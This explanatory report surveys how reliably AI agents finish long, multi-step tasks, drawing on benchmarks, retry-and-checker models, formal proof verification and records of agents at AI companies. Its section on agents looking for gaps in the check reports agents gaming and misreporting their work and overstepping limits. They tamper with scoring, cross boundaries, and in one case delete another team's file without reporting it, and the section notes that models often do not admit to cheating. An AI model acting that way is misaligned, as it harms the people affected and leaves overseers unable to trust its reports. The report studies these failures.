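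Even with clear instructions, agents chose different plans on different runs, and some plans worked better than others. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used earlier successes and failures to write a plan for each task the agent hadn't yet completed on every run. After two rounds of this, GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 57.6% to 65.1% and Kimi 2.5's from 38.2% to 42.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 67.3% to 66.2%. Having the agent write a plan in advance and reuse it on every run helped little. The useful plans drew on earlier runs of the task, and the researchers told the planning system which of those runs had succeeded. An office could develop such plans for a job it repeats every week if somebody checked the early results, but not for a job that comes up only once.

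### Short tasks and one agent set-up

Most of these tasks are short. Rabanser and colleagues stopped each run after ten minutes on GAIA and five on τ-bench. CoworkerBench simulates a whole workday, but agents typically took about 15 minutes to get through it. Each run also started fresh, so a mistake saved in one run couldn't cause another in the next. These experiments measure how consistently an agent succeeds at short tasks, and an agent that passed all of them could still fail on a single task that lasts for days.

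These experiments are also too small to establish high reliability on any single task. An agent with an 80% success rate would succeed in all five of five runs about a third of the time. As with METR's missing 99% horizon, confirming a 99% success rate would take about 300 runs without a failure. A company could afford that for a cheap task it will repeat thousands of times, but doing it for every task in a benchmark would cost too much.

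Each result applies to a particular combination of model, tools and supporting software. Rabanser and colleagues used one set-up for each benchmark and warn that others could give quite different results. Barres and colleagues tried a second set-up, Cognition's commercial agent Devin, with Claude Opus 5.5 at high reasoning effort. It solved 35.0% of tasks on a single run and 11.1% on all three runs. In the researchers' own set-up, the same model solved 47.0% on a single run and 24.0% on all three at its highest effort, and 20.2% and 7.3% at low effort. Because the effort levels differed, it is unclear how much of the gap came from the software.

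*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft by Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), argues that a claim of reliability should apply only to one deployed system, including its model version, tools and access rights, and should lapse when any of these changes significantly. It also recommends withholding approval from a system that fails a minimum safety requirement, however high its average performance. A bank that followed this advice would have to repeat at least some of its tests after each important model update, and the previous version's good record wouldn't be enough to justify leaving the new one unattended.

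## Experiments that lengthen the task

These repeated tasks were mostly short, and METR's longer tasks differ from its short ones in difficulty as well as length. To isolate the effect of length, some researchers have varied how much of the same work they give models.

These experiments have to set the task's length in advance, because failed attempts add steps to a run. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a test in which agents answer questions using a chemistry simulator, GPT-5.1 answered correctly in about half of the runs that took five to seven steps, but in only one of the 11 runs that took 20 or more. The long runs mostly involved failed simulations and repeated calls.

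### A running total

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested whether models could carry out a long plan when given both the plan and the knowledge it required. Each model received a dictionary that paired common words with numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model got one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But by turn 15, even the best of the first group, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in most runs. With a constant 99% success rate per step, about 86% of runs would still have been free of mistakes at that point.

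The models got worse at individual steps as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors. With an entirely correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, so length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled a long correct history almost perfectly, but a history full of errors still made them less accurate.

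Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, didn't have this problem. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 after a history of wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. Their training may have favored reaching the right answer over continuing the pattern in the context. The removal of their earlier reasoning from the context may also explain the result.

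Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single answer. Without it, even very large models couldn't reliably add more than about six numbers. The table shows how many steps reasoning models could complete with at least 80% accuracy, and the error rate per step this would imply if the rate were constant.

| Model | Steps at 80% success | Implied errors per step |
|---|---|---|
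| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

On these figures, GPT-5 would get 99.99% of single steps right and Gemini 2.5 Pro 99.81%. Few benchmarks could detect the difference, but GPT-5 can handle a list 18 times as long. Under the series-system formula, a model with a constant success rate p per step can complete ln(s)/ln(p) steps at an overall success rate s, so cutting the error rate to a tenth allows about ten times as many steps. Sinha and colleagues argue that short benchmarks can make progress look slow for this reason. A forecaster who relied on them would expect agents to manage long autonomous tasks later than they do.

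Adding numbers is an unusually simple job, though, and the researchers say that doing it well is necessary but not sufficient for real work. *APPSim-Bench* (2026) tests agents on simulated phone apps and groups the tasks by how many steps a person needs. GPT-5 completed 44% of tasks with up to five steps, 31% with six to ten, and 14% with more than ten. No model completed more than 33% of the longest group. The groups contain different tasks, so they differ in more than length, but a model that can add 2,000 numbers can't necessarily be trusted with a job of a dozen steps.

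### The same steps in a longer task

Multiplying step success rates assumes that a step is equally hard in a short job and a long one. Zhao (2026) tested this in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, using chains of simple calculations in which each result feeds into the next. Each 24-step task was the first half of a 48-step task. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning on, attempted each of 100 chains eight times at both lengths.

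The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the task ended there, but in only 573 (72%) when it had 24 more steps to do. A forecaster using the 87% figure would have expected the model to complete at least 76% of the 48-step tasks. Judging from Zhao's figures, it completed at most 22%.

The harder first half explains only part of this shortfall. If the chance of failing at each step had stayed constant within each 48-step run, a 72% success rate on the first half would have meant at least 51% on the whole run. The model must therefore have failed at a higher rate in the second half, at least on some chains.

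In a follow-up experiment, most of the drop in accuracy on the first 24 steps came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions. These lists accounted for 11.5 percentage points while adding only 144 tokens (words or parts of words) to the input. A second reasoning model, gpt-oss-20b, was 31.5 points less accurate on its first 48 steps when the task grew from 48 steps to 96. So reasoning may stop a model from copying its earlier mistakes, but it doesn't prevent steps from getting harder when the task is longer. Both models are fairly small, and neither was working as an agent.

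### Sixteen steps along a hidden chain

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine models on four artificial tasks of increasing length, in 10,664 runs. In three of the tasks, the agent keeps account balances, tracks a variable or edits a piece of text. In the fourth, it follows a chain of links to a target and must call a tool to inspect each link before it can see the next. The table shows how often six of the models reached the target.

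| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |

Seven of the nine models succeeded every time at two steps, and none succeeded more than a third of the time at 16 steps. All the rates are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each comes from only about 15 runs, so the small differences mean little. The models were also old or small for September 2026, when the paper came out.

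Mittal concludes that success follows a "geometric law", in which each step has the same chance of success. This law fitted better than two other curves in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task, but it describes the strongest models in the table poorly. Qwen2.5-72B scored 87% at eight steps, which would imply 75% at 16 if its success rate per step were constant. It scored 13%, a drop that could not have been predicted from its perfect score at four steps.

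The paper's projections for longer jobs don't follow from the law either. Mittal reports an average success rate of 0.61 per step and projects 42% success at eight steps and 24% at 100. But 0.61^8 is about 2%, and 0.61^100 is practically zero. A constant per-step rate would have to be 0.90 to give the first projection and 0.986 to give the second.

Mittal may have projected a separate curve for each model and task and then averaged the results. The 24% at 100 steps would then come mostly from a minority of combinations that hardly ever fail, while success rates for the others would have fallen to near zero much earlier. Few individual agents would follow the averaged curve, so it would be a poor basis for deciding how much autonomy to give any of them.

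Mittal also claims that the hazard rises during a run, citing a fall in accuracy per step from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. This is weak evidence because when an agent keeps account balances, one wrong figure can make every later figure wrong, so accuracy can fall even if the chance of a new mistake stays the same. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring each addition separately, whether or not the previous total was right.

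The two studies also got different results from showing a model less of its history. This helped in the running-total task, where the model needs only the latest total, but in Mittal's tasks it made success fall faster with length, perhaps because the missing text contained something useful. *LEAD* (2026) reports that splitting a job into isolated steps helps more than only cutting the history. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), the error rate per step hardly changed as a puzzle grew, because the system prompted for each step separately.

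### Length in human time

*Beyond pass@1* covers more realistic work. It sorts 396 tasks into four groups by how long they would take a person, with equal numbers in software engineering, web research and document processing. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times in a standard set-up. The table gives their average success rate and their average score in each field, where a perfect score is 1 and partly finished work earns some credit.

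| Human time | Average success | Software score | Web research score | Document score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 5–30 minutes | 59.8% | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 30–120 minutes | 50.5% | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Over 2 hours | 52.1% | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

The software score halved, while the document score barely changed. One reason is that human time is a poor measure of how much an agent has to do. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, whereas a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25.

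Success on short tasks sometimes failed to predict which model would do better on long ones. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B both succeeded on about 75% of the shortest tasks, but on the longest tasks Llama succeeded 55% of the time and Qwen3 34%.

Most of the figures in *Beyond pass@1* show success falling more slowly than a constant failure rate would predict, although the paper concludes the opposite. The paper treats a 30-to-120-minute task as four times as long as a short one, so the constant-rate prediction is the short-task success rate raised to the fourth power. Eight of the ten models beat that prediction; DeepSeek V3, for example, succeeded on 85% of the longer tasks, compared with a predicted 74%. The true ratio of lengths is at least six, which would lower the predictions further. The experiment also stopped runs that used too many steps or too much text, which may have prevented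 some successes on long tasks.

### How the hazard can rise and fall at once

*Beyond pass@1* therefore agrees with Hamilton's finding, from METR's data, that the hazard falls as tasks get longer. Zhao's experiment shows the hazard rising within a run. These findings can both be true because Hamilton's compares different tasks, while Zhao's follows the same task from start to finish.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that half of an agent's tasks are hard and half are easy, but that the agent now becomes more likely to fail the longer it works on either kind. The table shows invented hazard rates for each hour.

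| | First hour | Second hour | Third hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Easy tasks | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| All tasks together | 26% | 22% | 15% |

The hazard rises in both rows but falls in the total, because most of the runs that reach the third hour are on easy tasks. Zhao proves a general version of this result. Hamilton's curves are compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within every task, and better measurement of the same curves couldn't settle which is true.

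Measuring hazard per hour of human time instead of per agent step can produce the same effect. If longer tasks need fewer agent steps per human hour, the hazard per hour can fall across tasks even while the hazard per step rises.

Zhao also tried to recover the hazard within tasks from METR's repeated runs. In METR's first data release, the estimated hazard rose for all five leading models. In the second, it rose for nine of ten, but for none when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The method also assumes that the start of a long task is as hard as a short task, which was false in Zhao's experiment. It is still unclear whether the hazard rises or falls when agents do realistic work.

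The timing of errors in failed runs doesn't resolve this either. Wang and colleagues found that the error behind a failure typically entered 18% of the way through the run. Their sample leaves out every successful run, so this doesn't show that the hazard is highest at the start. An agent can also continue long after a fatal mistake, like the one that waited 81 turns for a reply, and the longer it continues, the earlier the mistake falls as a share of the run.

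The curve across tasks is the right one for predicting whether an agent will finish a new job from the same mix of tasks, whatever happens within each run. The hazard within a run matters more for deciding how to divide a job. A fresh start halfway could help if the hazard rises during a run, but if the hazard is constant, splitting the job in two gains nothing unless somebody checks the work in between. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half of a chain as a separate task, the model's error rate returned to about that of a short task. But Zhao supplied the correct starting value, which a real user would have to verify.

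### Whole research projects

In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) gave an agent based on GPT-5 five machine-learning research projects, divided into 39 sub-tasks. The agent had to invent a method, test it and beat the best existing method in the materials provided. Over three runs of each project, it completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average, but it beat the existing method on a project's main sub-task in only one of the 15 runs.

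This gap mostly reflects two different standards, rather than the difficulty of getting many steps to all succeed. The sub-tasks are usually different datasets or settings for testing the same method, and completing one only requires a valid result. The agent got a valid result on the main sub-task in 12 of the 15 runs, so it usually failed because its method wasn't good enough. In its one success, it beat even the published human solution.

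When the researchers continued the best run on each project for up to another 12 hours, the results didn't improve. They also told the agent the main idea behind the human solution, but the results were poor, and they concluded that carrying out ideas was a bigger obstacle than finding them. In one of these runs, the agent sent more than 55 messages to monitor a training job without noticing that it had stalled.

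Two commercial agents with larger budgets completed more of the sub-tasks. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 completed 43%, and Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex completed 63%. Garikaparthi and colleagues found similar weaknesses in both. All three models date from the second half of 2025, so these rates probably understate what agents can do now.

### What newer models change

*ExeWorldBench* (Peng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few tests of more recent models. It asked models to write programs that simulate chain-reaction machines with 4 to 13 stages, built from parts such as ramps, dominoes and pendulums. Another AI model scored how well each stage worked and set off the next. When GPT-6 Astra wrote the program in one go, it scored about a fifth as much on 13-stage machines as on the shortest ones. Its score fell much less when it worked inside Codex, a coding tool in which it can run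 and revise its programs. Claude Fable 5.1's score, even inside the coding tool Claude Code, fell about as much as GPT-6 Astra's did when it wrote the program in one go.

The software around a model can therefore change how quickly its performance falls as tasks get longer. But the stages are parts of the finished machine, not steps the agent takes, and a 13-stage machine may be harder to design as well as longer. One broken stage can also make later stages fail.

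METR's latest time horizons leave little doubt that current agents can do much longer jobs than the models in most of these experiments. It is less clear whether their hazard still rises during a run. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, lists as an open question whether reliability on long tasks scales at all. No published experiment appears to lengthen the same agent task step by step for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. A company that wants to give either model a longer version of a job the model already does well would need to test it on the longer version.

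## Experiments in which errors are caught and corrected

A failed step ruins a workflow only if the failure goes uncaught. This is the strongest reply to the argument that small failure rates multiply into near-certain failure, and it applies to a lot of ordinary work. A coding agent whose code fails its tests can fix the code and rerun the tests, so its chance of finishing depends partly on how accurately the tests separate good code from bad.

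### A retry model with an imperfect checker

In *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) express this reply as a formula. They built Thea, software that lets a language model control robots. A coding agent gets an error message when a command fails, but a robot gets none when a cup slips out of its gripper. After each attempt, Thea therefore has a second model judge from camera images whether it worked.

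Suppose a step succeeds with probability p, and the checker gives the right verdict with probability α. Each attempt has four possible outcomes:

| | Checker passes it | Checker rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Step done correctly | pα | p(1 − α) |
| Step done wrongly | (1 − p)(1 − α) | (1 − p)α |

The agent tries again after any rejection, deserved or not, up to a limit of k attempts. The chance of a rejection is r = p(1 − α) + (1 − p)α. A step ends well if the checker rejects some number of attempts (perhaps none) and then passes a correct one, so its overall chance of success is

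p* = pα × (1 + r + r² + … + r^(k−1)) = pα × (1 − r^k) / (1 − r)

A job of n such steps succeeds with probability (p*)^n. The table applies this to an agent that gets 85% of steps right and has up to five attempts at each.

| Checker's accuracy | Failures per step | Chance of finishing 20 steps | Steps it can finish half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 15% | 4% | 4 |
| 90% | 2.0% | 67% | about 35 |
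| 99% | 0.19% | 96% | about 370 |
| 100% | 0.008% | 99.8% | about 9,100 |

A checker that guesses at random would be slightly worse than no checker. It would cut the chance of finishing 20 steps to 2%, because it would sometimes reject all five attempts.

More attempts hardly help once there are a few. With the 90% checker, unlimited retries would raise the chance of finishing from 67% only to 68%, because nearly all the remaining failures are wrong results that the checker has passed. With enough retries, the odds that an accepted result is wrong are

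((1 − p) / p) × ((1 − α) / α)

With a checker, only the errors it misses count toward the failure rate per step, and the product rule applies to that rate instead of the agent's own error rate. The chance of finishing still falls exponentially with the length of the task unless the checker is perfect, but it can fall far more slowly.

The agent's and the checker's error rates enter the formula in the same way, so improving the checker can help more than improving the agent. With the 90% checker, an agent that improved from 85% to 95% per step would finish 89% of 20-step jobs, while the original agent would finish 96% if the checker improved to 99%. A benchmark that scores single attempts would reflect only the agent's improvement.

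To measure α for Thea, the researchers showed its checker 90 moments from robot runs, 30 each after a success, after a failure and in mid-task. Its average accuracy was 93.3%. It never rejected a success, but it passed two of the failures and four of the unfinished attempts, so all its mistakes were the harmful kind. With a checker that is 93% accurate, an agent that gets 80% of steps right would finish 91% of five-step tasks, compared with 33% without one. But 30 failures is a small sample. The true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 22%, so the agent might finish anywhere from 76% to 99% of those tasks.

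On real robots, Thea did better than five other systems at three levels of difficulty, and its lead grew as the tasks got longer. Two of the other systems were the same grasping programs that Thea uses as tools, run without a checker. Each system had only 15 or 20 trials per level, and Thea also differed in how it planned and moved, so its lead can't be attributed entirely to the checker.

The model assumes that every retry has an independent chance of success. Wang, Wang and colleagues consider this cautious, since a good system finds out why an attempt failed and changes the next one. But the assumption is too optimistic for an agent like B, which fails some tasks every time. Suppose the agent cannot do a step, and the checker misses one wrong result in ten. If the agent gets up to five attempts, the chance that a wrong result gets through is 41%, compared with 10% for a single attempt.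 Retrying can therefore turn a visible failure into a hidden one. Like the model of AI chains, this one assumes that failed attempts do no damage.

### A million steps without an error

If no separate checker is available, a system can compare several answers to the same question. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* did this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The researchers, from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, used 20 disks, which take 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models that tried to write out a whole solution managed five or six disks, or at most 63 moves, before their success rate collapsed.

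The system gave each move to a separate call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model. Each call received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. The system kept sampling answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. In the worst case, where all the wrong answers agree with each other, an answer with a lead of k votes is correct with probability

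1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

If the required lead is one vote, the first answer wins. Each additional vote in the lead multiplies the odds of being right by p / (1 − p), which helps as much as a checker as accurate as the model would.

The model got roughly one move in 1,000 wrong. At that rate, an unchecked run has practically no chance of making a million moves without an error. Requiring a lead of two would raise the chance to 35%, and a lead of three would raise it to 99.9%. In the experiment, the system made every move correctly.

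It also discarded any answer longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, without checking whether it was right. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time. Removing them barely changed the average error rate because they were so rare, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Those moves are the main danger to a voting system, though they hardly affect the average error rate. The voting on one move took 18 rounds.

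The amount of voting needed per move grows slowly with the length of the job. At an error rate of one in 1,000, a 95% chance of a perfect run requires a lead of two votes for a thousand moves, three for a million and four for a billion. The total computation for s moves therefore grows in proportion to s × ln(s), only a little faster than the number of moves. But it grows exponentially with the number of moves in each call, because long answers are rarely entirely right. At the same error rate, a call producing 10,000 moves would get them all right about once in 22,000 tries.

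Few jobs divide into steps this cleanly. The researchers supplied the strategy and defined the steps in advance. They chose the puzzle only to test whether models can carry out a long plan, and acknowledge that a conventional program could solve it. The position of the disks also provides all the information each call needs, whereas a customer-service agent may have to remember a remark from the start of the conversation. And because each move has a single right answer, the system can compare votes exactly. Two good replies to a customer will differ in wording, so the system would need a judge to decide whether they mean the same thing, and that judge could be wrong.

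Voting also fails when the model makes the same mistake in most samples. If a model reads a refund policy correctly in 40% of samples and misreads it the same way in the other 60%, sampling until one reading leads by three votes will pick the correct one only 23% of the time. The paper leaves open whether some important problems can't be divided into small enough steps, though it reports promising early results from having models divide up large multiplications themselves.

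A vote among attempts at a whole task can only choose an answer that one of them produced, so the twenty runs per task on Thinkingbox show the most that voting could achieve. Perfect voting over those runs would have raised GPT-6 Astra's average by only about 13 points, but it could have raised Kimi-K3's by more than 36.

### Proofs that a computer checks

A mathematical proof is close to a pure series system, because one false step can invalidate everything that depends on it. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how a tiny error can undo a proof that seemed complete, even after mathematicians have checked it repeatedly. Lean, a proof assistant introduced in 2013, automates much of this checking. A mathematician writes the proof as code, and a program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

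AI systems have used such checkers on very long chains of reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down and produce infinite speeds. According to Live Science, about 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, and a computer checked the proof. Much of what the agents wrote along the way may have been wrong, but those errors didn't affect the result as long as the final proof passed the check.

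The longest published case is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, who found the proof with Anthropic's Claude, released it in November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports running all 175,187 files through Lean's kernel without an error. A second, independently written kernel accepted all 1,484,729 declarations (definitions and proved statements) on which the main theorems depend. If each declaration had independently had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an undetected error, the proof would have had only a 23% chance of being sound.

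In terms of the retry model, a formal checker almost never passes a wrong step. When it rejects a mistake, the agent has to try again, so a longer proof takes more work but is hardly more likely to be wrong once the checker accepts it. The checker could still have a bug, or the code could prove something other than the Riemann hypothesis, but these risks don't multiply with the number of steps.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers dealt with both risks within about a day. They ran several checkers written in different programming languages, two of which have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. People therefore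 had to judge one short statement instead of 17 million lines. An AI chain also works best when one easy check at the end reveals any earlier mistake.

Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed every check. The original was therefore more than 200 times as long as it had to be, though the extra length didn't make it less correct. People took longer to understand the proof. By 22 November, Rubinstein's readable guide to it had reached 265 pages and still relied on 13 hypotheses that it didn't prove.

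These successes don't show how often agents fail at such problems, because a failed search produces nothing to publish. A checker also can't supply an idea that the agent never has. But the proofs do show that a chain of more than a million dependent parts can come out right when a checker verifies every part. A forecaster who applied the product rule to an agent's success on single steps would have called this impossible.

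Most work has no equivalent of Lean. For example, no one can formally state the question of whether a television programming director should offer an advertiser a replacement slot. Even in software, most checks are much weaker than a proof.

### Tests that pass unusable code

Software tests check a program only on chosen examples, so they can miss faults that those examples don't expose. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), agents from early that year attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. They often wrote working code that the projects couldn't use as it stood. METR picked one run of each task at random and assessed whether the project could accept the change without substantial extra work. The reviewers looked for missing or incorrect core functions, thin tests, poor documentation, formatting errors and other problems with code quality.

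A larger study followed in March, when METR (2026) reported that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from agents released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, and their acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic score, according to a summary on the developer news site daily.dev. The estimate of one half already allows for the fact that maintainers don't always agree about human-written patches either.

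If an agent retries until its patch passes the tests and then moves on, these figures imply that only about half of its accepted patches would satisfy a maintainer. More retries wouldn't change that. In a run of five accepted patches, all five would satisfy a maintainer about 3% of the time. The benchmark's average therefore overstates by a factor of about two how much finished work these agents could deliver with tests as the only check.

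The figure is less informative about whether a long job would collapse, because a patch with poor formatting still works and later patches can build on it. But maintainers also rejected patches that failed at their main purpose or broke unrelated code, the faults most likely to spoil later steps. METR also notes that the agents, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback, so it doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do. A maintainer who explains a rejection provides a second and better check, and companies that review their agents' code already have this check.

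### Agents that look for gaps in the check

In the retry model, the checker misses errors by chance. An agent trying to pass a check may also look for ways to get errors past the checker. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The table shows, for some of the 20 models, the share of runs in which each cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

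| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, says cheating includes tampering with the scoring program, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. An automatic check of the free space would have passed that run.

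The margins of error are wide enough that the order of the best models is uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be due to chance. Two agents with similar average success could therefore need very different amounts of supervision.

Even a little cheating can undo much of the benefit of a good checker. Suppose an agent does a step correctly in 85% of attempts and cheats in 4%, and the checker catches every honest mistake but no cheating. This checker would look perfect in a test on honest mistakes, and the earlier table would give the agent a 99.8% chance of finishing 20 steps correctly. The true chance is 40%. If the agent cheated in only 1% of attempts, the chance would be 79%. Retries make the problem worse on steps the agent can't do honestly, because only a cheating attempt can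 pass.

Asking the agent whether it cheated is a poor safeguard. Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models didn't consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some described it as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules.

A checker is safer if the agent can't persuade or alter it. Thea's checker receives the camera images and a description of the intended result, but not the agent's reasoning or its account of the attempt. As a similar precaution, the volunteers who verified the Riemann proof ran their checkers on an exported copy that couldn't execute any code, in case the 17 million lines contained something malicious.

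## Records and surveys of agents doing real work

Researchers who build a benchmark choose the tasks and decide how to grade the results. At work, people choose which tasks to give an agent, step in when something looks wrong, and often have no correct answer to compare the result with. Records of this work are messier than test results, but they show how often agents finished tasks that somebody wanted done.

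### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI publishes some of the most detailed records, covering the agents its own researchers use for coding and experiments. Its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often these agents complete a task without a person intervening. The table gives the main results, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

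| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) describes an earlier version of the method behind the November figures. An AI classifier looks for evidence of how each task turned out, and OpenAI groups the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. The success rates exclude tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

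Leaving out the uncertain cases could distort the success rate considerably. If a fifth of all two-to-four-hour tasks had uncertain outcomes, the true rate could be anywhere from 37%, if all of them failed, to 57%, if all succeeded. The lower end seems more likely, because when agents fail, they often leave work that looks finished, as Li and colleagues found on Thinkingbox.

Success also varied widely between kinds of work. From August to mid-October, agents completed an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve finished models. Udinmwen (2026), in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of … research tasks*, presents the 25% as a 75% failure rate, which is too harsh because some of the remaining tasks may have succeeded after a person stepped in.

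The spread makes the trend harder to interpret. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise since March may not come only from better agents. Suppose monitoring and serving code were the only two kinds of work. If monitoring grew from 10% of the tasks to 40%, the average would rise from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. Learning what to delegate is still progress for the company, and it is what agent B needed in the earlier example. But it would stop raising the average once researchers knew which tasks to delegate.

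According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), researchers interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgement and objected to "AI slop". They credited humans with the ideas sampled from the work on GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months, which suggests that agents can be very valuable even when they need frequent correction.

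### An automated research intern

In the September report, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated research intern, which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later, it estimated that agents completed only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own.

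The two statements are compatible, because the definition of an intern includes human direction and sets no success rate. A rough calculation shows how much they differ in practice. Hamilton compared Weibull and logistic curves on METR's data, and two success rates are enough to fit either one. The table shows both curves fitted to OpenAI's results, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two groups. Each range covers both curves.

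| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Task length at 50% success | 35–51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Task length at 80% success | 3–13 minutes | 10–16 minutes |

On the same curves, the October agents would complete 14% to 17% of tasks that take a person three eight-hour days. So OpenAI could truthfully say that its agents can do tasks of a few days, even though they would fail about five in six such tasks if a researcher left them to work alone. The 80% figures and the three-day estimate lie well outside the range of the data, so they could be wrong by a large factor.

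Human help accounts for much of the difference. Over the six months before the September report, a person intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If that was still true in October, agents succeeded at more than 70% of these tasks with help, compared with 35% without it. The share needing help may have fallen since, but these figures suggest that agents may be able to do twice as many tasks as they can be left to do alone.

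Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. The Rundown AI explains that leading means doing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and that the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The estimate weights tasks by human working time, so one long task counts for more than several short ones. Because OpenAI uses a different measure, its 46% can't be compared with Anthropic's 26% to judge whose agents are better.

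OpenAI also gives a reason to be careful about adding up task successes. In research, it says, "capabilities advance when all the steps go right together", and a failure anywhere can hold back the whole loop. This is close to Kremer's O-ring model. If a project needed one serving-code task and one monitoring task, with independent outcomes, agents would finish both without help about 20% of the time, although their average success on the two is 52%. But researchers check and redo work, so a failed task usually delays a project instead of ruining it.

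Errors can still spread when nobody catches them before publication. On 6 October, OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model, many with formal versions of the proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. It also revised 14 others. In this case, readers and authors lost some time, and the public release probably helped expose the errors quickly.

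### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

Naam used OpenAI's November data and similar data in Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon to argue that forecasts based on benchmarks badly overestimate what agents can do at work. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single score. Naam converted each model's ECI score into an expected 80% time horizon on METR's tasks, then compared that with the 80% horizon in the companies' own work.

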